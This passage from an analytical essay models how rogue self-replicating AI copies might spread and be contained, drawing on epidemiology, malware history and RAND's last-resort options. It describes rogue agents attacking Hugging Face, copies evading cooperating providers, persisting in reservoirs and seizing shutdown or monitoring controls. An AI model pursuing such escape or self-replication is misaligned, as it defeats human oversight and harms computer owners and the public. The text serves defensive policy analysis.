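| Alerts for unusual use | Useful, mainly on small accounts | Useful, mainly on small accounts | Little help, since the agents were already busy |
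| Suspension | Stops all copies on the account | The same | Also stops the agents' proper work |
| Warnings between providers | Help find copies elsewhere | Stop agents from switching providers | Help others block the same text or channel |
| Refusal of model access | No effect | Stops every agent the provider recognises | Works if the agents rent their model |

If agents behave unsafely, a model provider could filter out a known harmful plan and leave the agents running. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own models, so no separate model provider could have refused to serve them. Heim and colleagues argue that rules for computing providers should also apply when a company uses its own chips, so that it can't avoid the rules by calling the work internal.

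### When a fifth of the hosts are out of reach

Suppose cooperating providers own 80 per cent of the machines suitable for a copy, which is close to the combined share of CoreWeave, xAI and the five largest owners of AI chips. These providers remove each copy after two days on average, while copies on the other 20 per cent of machines last two months. As in the earlier examples, each copy sets up a new one every six days on average, and new copies land on suitable machines at random.

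The average copy then survives for 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 60 = 13.6 days. Dividing by six gives an R of about 2.3, so the population grows.

Nearly all of this growth comes from machines outside the providers' control. A copy on one of these machines makes ten new copies in its 60 days. Eight land with cooperating providers, who soon remove them, but two land on other uncovered machines and last another 60 days. Those two are enough to double the uncovered population each generation, even if the providers removed every copy on their own machines instantly.

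The table shows what would change the result.

| Situation | R |
|---|---|
| Nobody cooperates, and all copies last 60 days | 10 |
| Providers with 80% of hosts remove copies in 2 days | 2.3 |
| The same providers take 2 hours | 2.0 |
| The same providers take 3 weeks, as METR did | 4.8 |
| Cooperation extends to 94% of hosts, with removal in 2 days | 0.9 |
| Providers still cover 80%, but copies elsewhere last only 20 days | 0.9 |

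Once providers remove copies within two days, removing them faster hardly helps. Providers would do more good by helping smaller companies find copies, or by persuading those companies to cooperate. Software repairs that halved the copying rate would also help, lowering R to 1.1. Extending cooperation from 80 to 85 per cent of hosts would then bring R below one.

The cooperating providers would still slow the outbreak a great deal. The population in this example would double about every 25 days instead of about every five, so in 50 days it would grow fourfold instead of about 1,800-fold. The slower growth could leave enough time to write and install repairs. But about three quarters of the running copies would be on uncovered machines, so a provider that counted only the copies on its own servers would badly underestimate the outbreak.

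The uncovered share may be larger than a fifth, because much of the largest owners' computing power is not for rent. Meta has no cloud business, and Google uses many of its chips for its own products and research. If copies rarely get onto those chips, smaller owners hold a larger share of the machines that copies can reach. With a third of reachable hosts uncovered, R would be 3.6. It would be higher still if copies could recognise and avoid cooperating providers.

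### Foreign providers and small clouds

In the example, cooperation alone stops the growth only if it covers more than 93 per cent of hosts. Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of AI computing power, and smuggled chips could add another 1.5 to 8 per cent. If none of these owners cooperated, nearly all other hosts would have to be covered, and even that might not be enough.

Chinese companies would have their own reasons to remove rogue copies, which would be using their chips without paying. But they might not act within days on a warning from a foreign competitor, or trust it enough to share what they knew. Heim and colleagues warn that strict rules in only some countries could push AI work towards places with weaker oversight. Honest customers might move there to avoid paperwork, and rogue copies would last longer wherever nobody removed them.

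Smaller clouds in friendly countries may be just as big a problem. According to Epoch, Nvidia's sales to government-backed national projects are mainly to customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Those governments would presumably help in an emergency, but each country has its own cloud companies, and a small one may have nobody on duty at the weekend who can tell a rogue copy from a busy customer.

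### The harm a provider can do

A provider that acts fast will sometimes cut off the wrong customer. If it has 100,000 customers who use AI chips and wrongly suspends one in a thousand each month, that adds up to 1,200 wrongful suspensions a year, even if no rogue copy ever appears. Some of these customers might run hospital systems or have no backup elsewhere.

Honest work can look suspicious. METR's normal tests involve bursts of heavy use, so an automatic cut-off strict enough to quickly catch the thieves who targeted it might also have interrupted its research. Safeguards stopped commercial models from helping Hugging Face investigate the July attack, and it would have responded more slowly without an open-weight model to run instead.

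Providers could reduce the damage by acting in stages. They could first stop an account from renting more servers, which prevents growth but leaves existing work running. They could then call the owner on a number they had already verified, and pause the servers only if nobody could explain the activity. A provider that had already identified its customers could do this in hours. That speed is a better reason for identity checks than the chance that a rogue AI would fail one.

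Reliance on a few companies also creates a single point of failure. Heim and colleagues note that attackers have broken into computing providers before, and that an attack on a large AI deployment could shut down dozens of critical services nationwide. Anyone who took over the system that lets a provider stop any server could do enormous harm, and a rogue copy could use it to start new servers for itself or switch off the monitoring. Providers would need to protect these controls better than almost anything else they own, and require more than one person to approve any large shutdown.

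Some of the largest cloud providers also develop AI models, which creates a conflict of interest. Google and Microsoft do both, and Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten cloud companies for the first time in the third quarter of 2026. If an agent escaped from one of these companies, the company would have to investigate itself and might have to shut down its own profitable services. Outside investigators with access to its records would provide some protection, but METR's inquiry at OpenAI took place only after the attack.

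### Models that don't need a data centre

This leverage depends on copies needing computers that somebody rents out or guards closely. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that developers may tune small models to do well on tests, so the lag may be longer for practical work.

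If that pattern holds, an ability that only the best models have today will reach powerful home computers in about a year. Plenty of machines would be available. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Dominates AIB GPU Market With 92% Share In Q1 2025* gives a forecast of 2.8 billion PC graphics chips in use by 2028. About 15 per cent would be separate graphics cards. Only the better cards could run a capable model, but even one per cent of all the separate cards would be about four million. The television boxes in Anthropic's experiments are weaker still, yet together they could run a model.

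A cloud provider can't suspend any of these devices. It could still refuse to serve an agent that rented its model, and download sites could stop supplying weights to suspicious addresses. The device's owner, the internet provider, or whoever can send the device a software update would have to remove any copy that already had its weights.

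## Could defensive programs hunt the copies down?

A cloud provider can't reach copies on household devices, but another program could hunt for them. People have tried this against ordinary malware since the 1970s, using three designs. The first is a counter-replicator, which spreads from machine to machine by itself, as a worm does, and removes or blocks the hostile program wherever it arrives. In the second, police take over the channel criminals use to control infected machines and send a removal command through it. In the third, owners agree to keep a defensive program on their own machines, as they do with antivirus software.

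### A worm to cure a worm

Creeper, written in about 1971, was an experimental program that moved between computers on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and displayed a taunting message. The engineer Ray Tomlinson wrote another program, Reaper, which moved across the same network and deleted Creeper. Reaper worked, but the network was tiny and Creeper did nothing to avoid deletion.

The next famous attempt was Welchia, a worm that somebody released in August 2003 to remove another worm, Blaster. Blaster had begun to infect Windows computers a week earlier, on 11 August, through a flaw that Microsoft had patched less than a month before. Welchia entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to install the patch, but it searched for new machines so aggressively that its traffic clogged the networks it was supposed to help.

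The US Navy suffered some of the worst disruption. Blaster had done no damage there because the Navy's antivirus software already recognised it. Staff were still testing Microsoft's patch, since earlier patches had caused trouble. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that Welchia then infected thousands of the Navy's computers and nearly halted web services on 50,000 Navy machines. At the State Department it slowed normal communications "to a crawl", a spokesperson said in Internet News' *Welchia Hits State Department Computers*. It also shut down cash machines at two financial institutions, according to ATM Marketplace's *Invasion on ATM OS shut down machines in August* (2003). In *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms* (2003), the worm researcher Weaver thought the Navy's experience should end the debate about defensive worms.

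Welchia probably did little to end the Blaster outbreak. Blaster's activity peaked within a day, fell for about four days as people cleaned or disconnected their machines, and had already levelled off when Welchia appeared. Welchia also didn't eliminate Blaster. More than two years later, Microsoft's removal tool was still deleting 500 to 800 copies of Blaster a day, according to *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* (Naraine, 2005).

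Welchia did have one useful safety feature, an instruction to delete itself from 2004 onwards. Without it, Welchia might have lasted as long as the worm it was written to remove. Van Dussen (2004), in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*, estimated that people had cleaned only 20 to 30 per cent of the machines Welchia infected. It apparently deleted itself from the rest when they restarted after 1 January, and network traffic returned to normal.

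### Hajime, BrickerBot and the household devices

In 2016 a program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other household devices, mostly by trying factory-set passwords. Its operators used the devices to flood websites with traffic. Hajime, a worm discovered that October, tried the same passwords and two more. Symantec's *Hajime worm battles Mirai for control of the Internet of Things* (2017) found no code in Hajime for attacking websites. Once installed, the worm closed four entry points that other malware used and displayed a message from its author, who claimed to be "just a white hat, securing some systems".

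However, Hajime left its author a way to run new commands on every device. Symantec pointed out that the author could later decide to use the whole network for attacks. The protection also lasted only until a device restarted, because Hajime stored its changes in working memory. The device then went back to its factory password and open entry points, and whichever worm found it next could take it.

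Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, tracked the worm for four months in 2018. About 40,000 devices were running it at any time, with a peak of about 95,000. Half of the installations disappeared within about five hours, probably because devices restarted and caught the worm again, though the researchers could not confirm this. They cite estimates that Mirai was running on 200,000 to 300,000 devices for much of 2016 and 100,000 in 2017. Many other programs were competing for the same devices, so we can't simply credit Hajime with Mirai's decline.

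BrickerBot's creator used a harsher method, destroying the software on vulnerable devices so that nothing could use them. This is preemptive culling without the owner's permission or any compensation. The stated aim, according to F5's *BrickerBot*, was to remove easy targets for networks like Mirai. Slashdot's *Author of BrickerBot Malware Retires, Says He Bricked 10 Million IoT Devices* reports that, on retiring, the creator claimed to have disabled more than 10 million devices, listed outages this had caused at internet providers, and published the program's code, which other criminals could then use. ICS-CERT, the US government's team for industrial computer security, issued an alert that treated BrickerBot as an attack.

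### Hunters that run out of prey

Predator-prey theory from biology helps explain when defensive programs can eliminate every copy. In the 1920s, Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra separately wrote equations for a predator and its prey. Predators multiply when prey is plentiful and starve when it is scarce. The prey can then recover, so both populations rise and fall repeatedly.

A counter-replicator behaves like a predator if it sets up a new hunter only when it finds a hostile copy. The number of hunters then grows only if

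share of machines with a copy × machines a hunter checks in its lifetime > 1

Suppose 100,000 machines could run a copy. Each hunter checks 100 random machines a day and lasts ten days on average, so it makes about 1,000 checks in total. The hunters can replace themselves only while at least one machine in 1,000 has a copy.

If 10,000 machines have copies when the hunters arrive, the hunters multiply rapidly. Within days there could be 10,000 hunters and no copies left on any machine they can enter. With nothing more to find, the hunters then disappear at about 10 per cent a day. If copies double every five days when left alone, stopping their growth takes 139 hunters, and the number of hunters falls below that after about 43 days. A single copy that survived on a machine the hunters could not enter could then start to spread again. By the time it had 100 descendants, about six weeks later,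 only about two hunters would be left.

The Soviet biologist Georgy Gause saw both outcomes in test tubes in the 1930s. In a bare tube, a predatory microbe ate all its prey and then starved. When Gause added sediment where some prey could hide, the predators starved first and the prey recovered.

Hunters can therefore eradicate copies only if enough of them keep searching after they stop finding any. In the example, defenders could run slightly more than 139 hunters continuously from their own servers. If each hunter needed one A100 chip, that would cost about $3,300 to $6,700 a day. But the cost rises with the number of machines to search. For 100 million household devices, defenders would need 139,000 hunters working at the same speed, costing $3.3 million to $6.7 million a day.

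### Vaccines that spread

A program that protects every vulnerable machine it reaches, infected or not, doesn't depend on finding copies. It works like a transmissible vaccine, which passes from a vaccinated person to others and protects them too. The oral polio vaccine does this to some extent, because it contains a weakened live virus that children can pass on.

As with any vaccine, the share of machines that are immune must exceed 1 − 1/R to stop the rogue copies from spreading. How readily the defensive program must spread depends on how long its protection lasts. Let V be the program's reproduction number, the average number of machines that one protected machine would pass it to if no others were protected.

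If protection is permanent, the program spreads until it runs short of unprotected machines. The share z that it eventually reaches satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−Vz)

If protection disappears when a machine restarts, the defensive program has to keep reinfecting machines, and the protected share settles at 1 − 1/V. This share exceeds 1 − 1/R only if V is larger than R.

| R of the rogue copies | Share of machines to protect | V needed if protection is permanent | V needed if protection wears off |
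|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | over 50% | about 1.4 | over 2 |
| 5 | over 80% | about 2.0 | over 5 |
| 10 | over 90% | about 2.6 | over 10 |

A defensive program with lasting effects can thus win even if it is much less contagious than the copies. One with temporary effects has to be more contagious than the copies and keep running as long as any of them remain. Hajime had temporary effects and used nearly the same passwords as Mirai, so its V was probably not much higher than Mirai's R. In March 2018 its author added a way for it to survive restarts on some devices. The share of installations that lasted more than a day rose from 18 per cent before the change to 24 per cent a few weeks after it, but Hajime had also begun to infect a new type of router, which may explain the increase.

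Welchia installed a real patch, so its protection should have been permanent. But it left many machines unprotected, and its traffic did harm. The equations also assume that protection works against every later attempt. Even a permanent vaccine is less effective if a copy can find another way into a patched machine, as the Toronto worm could.

A vaccine that spreads can also change. In places where few children are vaccinated, the weakened polio virus has sometimes circulated long enough to regain its ability to paralyse. An ordinary worm does not mutate by itself, but an AI hunter that rewrote its own instructions could. Any versions that lost their expiry date would then outlast the others.

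### Using the criminals' own controls

Police have had better results by taking over a channel that already reaches the infected machines, because their removal program doesn't have to spread on its own. The largest such operation targeted Emotet, a program that criminals used to install other malware, including ransomware. Investigators identified about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected between April 2020 and January 2021, according to the Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*.

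In January 2021 police in several countries took control of Emotet's servers and replaced the malware on them with a file of their own. Infected computers downloaded this file in their next routine update, and it cut the computers off from the criminals. On 25 April a further step removed Emotet from roughly one million computers, according to SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* (2021).

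Emotet came back in November. Another criminal network, TrickBot, had survived and installed new copies of Emotet on computers it already controlled, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021). Emotet had distributed TrickBot in earlier years, and the police file was not designed to remove other malware. Black Lotus Labs' *What Global Network Visibility Reveals about the Resurgence* (2022) counted about 130,000 infected devices in 179 countries by the following March, and Trend Micro's *Emotet Returns, Now Adopts Binary Padding for Evasion* (2023) reports that Emotet's operators were still setting up new servers in early 2023.

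The operation was still worthwhile, since the new network was less than a tenth of the old one's size after four months. But although police had removed the infection, they hadn't made the computers immune, caught the criminals or dealt with TrickBot. A campaign against rogue AI could fail in the same way if it removed the running copies but left behind stolen passwords or an ordinary worm that could reinstall them.

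The FBI has run smaller and more precise operations. In early 2021, several groups of hackers broke into email servers running Microsoft Exchange and left behind web shells, small programs that let them get back in. Owners removed thousands of the shells, but hundreds remained at the end of March. With a court's permission, the FBI sent a command through each remaining shell left by one of the groups, telling the server to delete only that shell. The Justice Department (2021) warned that the operation did not patch the servers or remove any other malware.

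A later operation targeted PlugX, spying software that hackers working for the Chinese government had used since at least 2014. A French security company, Sekoia.io, had found a command that made the software delete itself. The FBI first checked that the command did not affect the computers' normal functions. It then obtained nine warrants, the first in August 2024, and by January 2025 had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the Justice Department. Internet providers afterwards told the owners, most of whom had not known their computers were infected.

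Defenders could most easily capture a similar channel from agents that rent their model, because every action these agents take comes from the model provider. A provider that recognised such an agent could refuse to serve it, or could send it an instruction to report its location or delete its files, which the agent's own software would carry out. Copies that run their own weights may have no such channel unless they share a message board or a server for updates. Hajime had no central server to seize, and it accepted only messages signed with its author's secret key. A careful rogue population could use the same protections.

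### Defenders that are already there

A program the owner has installed doesn't need to break in, and it can watch a machine continuously. The Navy's recovery from Welchia shows how quickly this can work. On a Monday night, Symantec issued an update that recognised the worm. The Navy's contractor began to install it within minutes, and by Wednesday morning the outbreak was contained.

AI could make these defenders better at recognising a copy that looks different on every machine. Hugging Face used AI agents to investigate the July attack. But an AI defender has to read the files and messages of the program it is investigating, and those may contain text designed to mislead it, so it needs tight limits on what it can do without approval.

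The other weakness is coverage, because when R is 5, even perfect defenders have to be on more than 80 per cent of the machines that copies could use. Owners of expensive servers may reach that level, but there is often nobody who would install a defender on an off-brand television box, the kind of machine for which a counter-replicator is most tempting.

### RAND's three options of last resort

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American policy research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers a far worse emergency, in which a rogue AI is spreading around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat to humanity or the US government. He looks only at measures that could work worldwide and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. That excludes cutting power to particular data centres, for example.

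Vermeer describes two kinds of defensive program. One kind, "digital vermin", would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up processing power on useless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. They would need to be adaptable and good at breaking into computers. Vermeer would ideally include an off switch, but notes that the rogue AI might find and use it.

Like a spreading vaccine, vermin would have to reach most of the suitable machines to stop copies with a high R. Unlike a vaccine, they would take those machines away from their owners. If vermin filled most of the world's AI chips, hospitals and businesses couldn't use those chips either.

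"Hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer mainly doubts whether such a program could be both strong enough to win and safe enough to control. The restrictions that kept it under control might make it lose to a rogue AI that had none. But its makers could give it whole data centres, a large advantage over a rogue AI that had to find computing power wherever it could. With that supply, the number of hunters also need not fall as rogue copies became scarce.

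Another option is to shut down the internet, which would stop copies from spreading or coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

| Target | Main obstacle | How a rogue AI might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| The system that chooses routes between networks | The US would need control of nearly all the largest network operators, many of them foreign | Setting up its own routes through smaller networks |
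| The directory that turns website names into numerical addresses | Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, three of them outside the US, and many networks keep their own copies | Using the numerical addresses directly |
| Cables and the buildings where networks connect | More than 1,500 such buildings and 600 undersea cables, existing or planned | Satellites, private cables and links within countries |

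He thinks attacking the directory is the most feasible of these, since nine of the twelve organisations are American and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Most look-ups would fail after about a day. But the directory exists mainly for people's convenience, so losing it might barely affect a capable AI. He thinks it is impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet in any useful time, although disabling the 10 to 20 busiest connection points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic.

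Even a successful shutdown would only contain the rogue AI. People would still have to remove it from each machine and organise the work without the internet. Payments, emergency services and industrial controls could fail in the meantime.

The last option is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics on the ground. At full strength, the pulse could induce 500 volts across a one-centimetre conductor. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field tenfold, and data centres may be well shielded by accident. Each explosion would strongly affect only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

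Vermeer lists four conditions that would all have to be met: the pulse destroys enough of the right equipment, enough suitable weapons exist, the damage hurts the AI more than it hurts people's ability to fight it, and other nuclear powers don't retaliate. He considers this combination extremely unlikely. Such an attack would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war to other countries.

He concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable. He rates the AI hunting programs as the most promising but calls them highly speculative. He suggests using the three in sequence, starting with the hunting programs, then shutting down the internet to stop any remaining copies from spreading, and using a nuclear pulse only if everything else had failed. Since acting alone would probably not be enough, he urges governments to plan together before a crisis and to put most of their effort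 into prevention.

That pessimism applies to an extremely capable AI that has already spread worldwide. A few thousand copies of a mid-sized open-weight model would be a much weaker opponent, and the measures he leaves out would be far cheaper than any he considers.

### Speed and reach against control

The case for a counter-replicator is that legal and manual methods can be too slow. At least four months passed between the FBI's first PlugX warrant and the expiry of its last. A population of rogue AI copies that doubled every five days would double about 25 times in that period.

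A counter-replicator can still be slow to catch up. Suppose 10,000 copies exist and double every five days, and defenders release one hunter program that doubles every day. The hunters would take about 17 days to match the copies in number, and by then there would be about 100,000 of each. Starting with 1,000 hunters would cut that to about four days. Ordinary software updates are faster, so letting a defensive program spread by itself mainly helps on machines that don't receive updates.

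False alarms would be a problem on those machines, as they would in a mass shutdown, because many people run popular open-weight models lawfully. Mistakes would also be harder to reverse, since the program would delete the model instead of pausing the machine.

A working counter-replicator is, by definition, a population of programs that sustains itself on other people's computers. If its makers gave it an AI model so that it could devise its own ways into machines, they would have built much the same thing they were trying to stop. An attacker who captured a copy could redirect it or study how it enters machines, and BrickerBot's author gave its code away. An expiry date limits the damage only if the program cannot remove the date.

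Breaking into a computer without permission is illegal in most countries, whatever the intruder does there, and a worm approved by one country can spread to others. Even the Emotet operation was legally delicate. According to the security company Malwarebytes, quoted in TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*, the American court papers stressed that foreign police, not the FBI, had replaced the file on the server. A government that found an unknown program deleting software in its networks might also take it for an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which people playing senior US officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They needed to establish who was responsible before they could shape an international response. A second self-spreading program on the same networks would make it harder to establish who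 was responsible.

Defenders can get much of a worm's speed without releasing one. A central team could run hunter programs from its own servers, give them no ability to copy themselves, and let them enter only machines on a court-approved list. Governments could agree in advance who may authorise this and how to compensate owners for mistakes. When investigators found a way to remove the copies, police in each country could test the same command and send it on the same day.

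## Why do some outbreaks become permanent?

Emotet returned within seven months of the police clean-up because another criminal network, TrickBot, was still running and could reinstall it. Epidemiologists would call TrickBot a reservoir, a place where an infection survives beyond the reach of control measures and can spread again. Reservoirs have kept some diseases going through decades of expensive campaigns, and a rogue AI population could have several.

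### What makes a disease eradicable

Dowdle set three conditions for eradication: a measure that stops transmission, a practical test for infection, and a microbe that cannot survive without people. Governments also need the political will to continue the work when hardly anyone is ill. Pakistan ran four large polio campaigns in 2026 that together reached more than 45 million children, and by early October it had recorded six cases.

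Smallpox met all these conditions. Rinderpest, a viral disease that killed most of the cattle it infected in severe outbreaks, is the only other disease that people have eradicated. One vaccination protected an animal for life, and animals that recovered stopped carrying the virus. A later version of the vaccine could last for weeks without refrigeration, so local animal health workers could carry it to remote herds in East Africa. The last known outbreak was in Kenya in 2001, and international agencies declared rinderpest eradicated ten years later.

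Rinderpest also infected wild buffalo, which nobody could vaccinate on a large scale. But the virus died out in wild herds once cattle stopped reinfecting them, because the herds were too small and scattered to sustain it.

### How many hosts does an infection need?

An infection's critical community size is the smallest population in which it can persist without being reintroduced from outside. The statistician Maurice Bartlett worked this out for measles in the 1950s. In English and Welsh cities with more than about 250,000 to 300,000 people, measles was always present. In smaller towns it disappeared between epidemics and returned only when somebody brought it in.

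People who recover from measles are immune for life, so the virus depends on a supply of newborn children. A city of 300,000 with 17 births per 1,000 people has about 5,100 births a year. If nearly every child eventually catches measles and carries it for two weeks, an average of about 200 people have it at any time. The number falls well below that between epidemics but seldom reaches zero. A town of 30,000 averages only about 20 cases, so between epidemics the last few patients can easily recover without infecting anyone.

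A rogue AI population would need far fewer hosts, because a wiped machine can be host to a new copy straight away. Suppose R is 1.5, each copy survives for 30 days on average, and the number of suitable machines is fixed. The standard equations for this kind of infection give the average time before the population dies out by chance:

| Suitable machines | Average time to extinction |
|---|---|
| 20 | 15 months |
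| 50 | between six and seven years |
| 100 | about 170 years |

With an R of 5, ten machines could sustain the population for about 70 years. Defenders can't rely on luck to end an outbreak unless they have already reduced it to a few machines or brought R below one.

If responders fixed each machine so that no copy could ever return, the infection would be more like measles, and the copies would need a supply of new vulnerable machines to persist. If one such machine appeared each week and each copy lasted 30 days, the supply could sustain only about four copies at a time, and a population that small would probably soon die out.

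### Why polio and Guinea worm are still here

Only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis, and most of the others cause no symptoms that a doctor would recognise as polio. A chain of 100 infections therefore has a 61 per cent chance of paralysing nobody. Smallpox teams could find nearly every patient by looking for the rash, but polio teams have to test sewage for the virus as well as look for paralysed patients.

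Wild polio is still endemic in only two countries, Afghanistan and Pakistan. In 2025 they had 52 cases between them, 31 of those in Pakistan (Herriman, *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan*, 2026). By 24 October 2026 there had been 48 cases of wild polio that year (The Sentinel, *World Polio Day 2026*, 2026), which suggests roughly 10,000 infections. Afghanistan had 42 of the cases, twice as many as in all of 2025. Health authorities there blame the large-scale return of refugees from Pakistan (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026).

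Pakistan has come very close to eliminating polio, which caused an estimated 20,000 cases a year there in the early 1990s. But the virus persists in places that *Pakistan reports 6th polio case of 2026* (Herriman, 2026) calls core reservoirs, such as the area around Peshawar and the Khyber district. People can carry it from there back to places that have cleared it.

Polio is also hard to eradicate because the oral vaccine contains a weakened virus that can become dangerous again. Some people with immune disorders carry this virus for years. A campaign could therefore eliminate wild polio and still have to fight polio that came from the vaccine.

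Guinea worm was even closer to eradication when a new reservoir turned up. People catch it by drinking water that contains tiny crustaceans carrying the larvae, and about a year later a worm up to a metre long emerges through the skin. There is no vaccine or cure, but filtering drinking water and keeping patients out of ponds prevent infection very well. Human cases fell from an estimated 3.5 million in 1986 to 10 in 2025, according to the Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026).

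When the campaign began, experts thought Guinea worm depended on people. In 2012 health workers in Chad began to find it in large numbers of dogs, and the programme has since recorded hundreds of infected animals a year, so ending human cases would no longer be enough to eradicate it. A campaign against rogue AI could make the same mistake if it cleared every server while copies still ran on a type of device nobody had thought to check.

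Elimination can be temporary. CIDRAP's *Episode 211* discusses how the United States could soon lose its measles elimination status. The country also eliminated the New World screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat the flesh of living animals, decades ago, but it has since found 45 cases, according to CIDRAP's *Quick takes*.

### Conficker's long tail

Nobody could eradicate the computer worm Conficker. Microsoft issued an emergency patch for a flaw in Windows on 23 October 2008, and four weeks later Conficker began to spread through that flaw. About 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report for the US government. By then a second version of the worm could also spread through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords. Conficker switched off Windows updates and antivirus programs and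 blocked access to security companies' websites.

At first, the Conficker worm did little except check for instructions. Each day, infected computers used a formula to generate 250 new internet addresses and tried to contact them. Its makers could take control by registering one of these addresses, so defenders had to block all 250. After researchers worked out the formula, Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and ICANN, which coordinates internet names, formed the Conficker Working Group to register or block each day's addresses in advance.

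The group made two small errors in March 2009, and Conficker's makers installed a new version of the worm on nearly a million computers. From 1 April, the new version generated 50,000 addresses a day. These were spread across 110 top-level domains, which are endings such as ".com" or ".de" (Microsoft, *The Story of Conficker, part 3*, 2009). The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries in more than 100 countries to cooperate, and it blocked most of the addresses. But the new version could also pass updates directly from one infected computer to another. In April it installed a fake antivirus program, which nearly a million people paid $50 to $100 for. Police arrested several people in 2011.

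By then the makers had lost control of most of the network and abandoned it. The working group considered this its greatest success and the clean-up its greatest failure, because millions of computers were still infected.

Infected computers kept contacting the seized addresses, and the group's servers logged each attempt, so researchers could measure how slow the clean-up was. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) analysed logs from February 2009 to September 2014. Infections peaked around the end of 2010, more than two years after Microsoft's repair, probably because the worm had run out of vulnerable machines. They then fell by 37 per cent a year in the median country. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. If infections kept falling by 37 per cent a year, it would take about 30 years for a million to fall to one.

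Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, set up national programmes to warn owners of infected computers through their internet providers and help them remove malware. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that the Conficker worm declined faster there than elsewhere. Two North American providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were soon reinfected. In many countries, the worm disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on, so the owners of infected computers were slower than average to replace them.

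Countries with more pirated software and less developed computing had much higher infection peaks. These two factors explained 78 per cent of the differences between countries, after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. Asghari and colleagues therefore recommend automatic repairs for every machine, including those with unlicensed software. According to CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete*, Asghari thought the remaining users "might remain infected forever". Conficker was still spreading in 2017, when the security company Trend Micro counted over 2.5 million infections, according to CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old*.

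The working group's method of seizing the channel that carries orders would help less against rogue AI. Without orders, a computer infected with Conficker could still spread the worm but did little else. A rogue AI copy that runs its own model can choose its next action without orders, so seizing a channel would make it harder for copies to coordinate but would leave each one active.

### Millions of devices that nobody maintains

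Microsoft kept issuing security updates for most of the computers that Conficker infected, but many cheap household devices never receive any. Kimwolf's network contains two million infected devices, and others are larger. In 2025 Google sued the operators of BadBox 2.0, a network that it said had infected more than 10 million Android devices. Criminals had infected some of them before they were sold.

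Networks of infected devices can survive an attempt to shut them down. In 2023 somebody sent a command that disabled most of Mozi, a network of infected routers and cameras, but a significant part of it was still active nearly two years later.

The number of infected devices indicates how many machines nobody maintains, but far fewer of those machines could run a rogue AI. If each copy needed 15 boxes, as in Anthropic's experiment, 10 million boxes could run at most about 670,000 copies. Many other devices are even weaker. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a model with one billion weights on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory and gave it three devices to control. The model tried to switch on a garage light that didn't exist. A model that makes such mistakes could not break into a machine and set up a successor.

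### Where could a rogue AI survive?

An outbreak can persist in places where copies keep running. Stored files can't sustain an outbreak, and they can restart one only if a person or another program runs them.

| Reservoir | What survives there | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unmaintained devices | Running copies | Sustains spread, if small models become able to do the whole job |
| Protected hosting | Running copies | Sustains spread |
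| Willing hosts | Running copies and files | Sustains spread and allows a restart |
| Public download sites | Weights files | Allows a restart, and makes spreading easier |
| Privately stored weights | Weights files | Allows a restart |

Protected hosting means renting servers from a company that ignores complaints, usually in a country whose authorities won't intervene. A small number of copies on such servers could sustain an outbreak on other networks. If 20 copies there each set up one copy elsewhere every six days, about three would arrive on other networks each day. In the earlier example, one arrival a day was enough to maintain a standing population, even though R was below one. Responders could block the servers' addresses, but the copies could connect through rented or hacked machines in other countries.

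People might also host copies on purpose, out of curiosity, for money, or because they believe an AI system has a right to exist. Running an open-weight model at home is usually legal, so officials might have no power to act until a copy broke into another computer system. A willing host could restart a copy each time somebody removed it. Persuasion may be the only practical response, as it often is with parents who refuse the polio vaccine.

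Copies that are already running can also fetch their weights from download sites. Even if a site withdraws a model, people who downloaded it still have the file and can upload it elsewhere.

### Weights on a disk and smallpox in a freezer

Privately stored weights resemble the last stocks of smallpox virus, which are a risk even though smallpox no longer exists in nature. Two laboratories officially hold the virus, one in the United States and one in Russia, and WHO inspects both. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox that had escaped from a university laboratory. In 2014 workers in the United States found forgotten vials of the virus in a storage room near Washington.

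Stored weights are much harder to track. Thousands of people may have a popular open-weight model, no register lists them, and each can make another copy in minutes. The comparison with smallpox is closer for a stolen private model, because its developer can search for the few people who have the file.

Stored smallpox becomes more dangerous over time, because most countries stopped vaccinating decades ago and fewer people are immune each year. A stored AI model, by contrast, probably becomes less dangerous as people repair the flaws it can exploit and defenders get better models of their own. These repairs offer only partial protection, because a worm like the Toronto prototype can look up newer flaws.

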